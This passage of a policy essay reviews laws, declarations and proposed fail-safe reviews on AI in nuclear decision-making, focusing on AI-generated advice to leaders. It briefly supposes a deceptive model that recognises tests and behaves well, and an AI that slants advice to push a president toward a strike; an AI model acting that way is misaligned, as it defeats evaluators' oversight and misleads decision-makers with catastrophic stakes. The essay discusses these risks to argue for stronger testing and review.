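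According to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, the defence act for 2026 requires American intelligence agencies to track and evaluate the performance of their AI, including its efficacy, safety and trustworthiness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation adds in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the provision covers data provenance, known limitations and continuing tests. Neither account mentions a bias toward alarm, though an agency could reasonably test for one under "efficacy".

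Tests work best against error and sycophancy. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well, and a test could miss a rare slant even without deception. If an AI slanted one answer in 1,000, a test of 300 questions would miss it 74% of the time. Developers replace models every few months, and a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Agencies would have to repeat the tests after each update and insert test files into everyday work, where the AI has less reason to suspect them.

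### Promises about the launch decision

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It is the best-known commitment on AI and nuclear weapons, but it is not binding. A president who ordered a strike after weeks of false reports would still comply with it. Shanahan welcomes the growing consensus on human control but thinks it overshadows the harder problem that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

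France, Britain and the United States had made a broader promise in a 2022 paper, to keep humans in control of and involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers advice, but the paper doesn't mention AI, as Shanahan points out. An American draft declaration on military AI contained similar wording, but the published version dropped every reference to nuclear weapons. The promise is also easy to keep in name only, because an analyst who pastes a chatbot's answer into a report is a human involved in informing the decision.

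American law concentrates on what happens after the president decides. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it names, as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, are the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. An AI that frightened a president into ordering a strike would leave all of these intact. The AGORA database lists the section as a "sense of Congress", a form that usually expresses an opinion without creating an enforceable duty. The policy also allows AI in early warning, according to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. Encode, which lobbied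 for the section, presents it as ensuring that AI strengthens human decision-making, which seems too generous.

In December 2025 the United Nations adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) expresses concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and about misleading AI output, which comes close to describing an AI that gives leaders slanted advice. But it calls for human control and oversight only of nuclear command, control and communications systems, which probably would not include an intelligence agency's chatbot.

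All the nuclear weapon states opposed even this resolution or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those against, so China must have abstained. France and Britain had already promised human control of their weapons, so a vote against doesn't prove that a government wants machines to control them. The United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI because, it said, the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" for the technology (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025).

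The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons, added no safeguards. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). It also failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). In October India, which is outside the treaty, told a UN committee that it supports the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans* reports. India's support is welcome, but like earlier promises, it covers the decision and not the advice leaders receive beforehand.

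#### Fail-safe reviews

Among proposed safeguards, the fail-safe review comes closest to covering the advice that reaches leaders. It is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that take account of AI, including its use in intelligence analysis. It argues that human control means little if decision-makers depend on AI-generated assessments. It also warns that earlier reviews assumed systems behave largely as designed and people can test them adequately, which may no longer be true.

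A review could still miss the danger if officials defined its scope too narrowly. An order from a deceived president is deliberate and authorised, so it counts as a failure only if reviewers take "inadvertent" to include a decision based on false beliefs. Reviewers would need access to the intelligence agencies' AI as well as the command system, and agencies have good reasons to limit access to both. People with the right expertise would also be hard to find. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that people who build frontier models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

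Shanahan suggests a useful first step, mapping how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely influences to the most dangerous, and giving the results to senior leaders. The map would go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so it would be better for a review held every few years to examine how an agency tests each new model than to certify a particular one.
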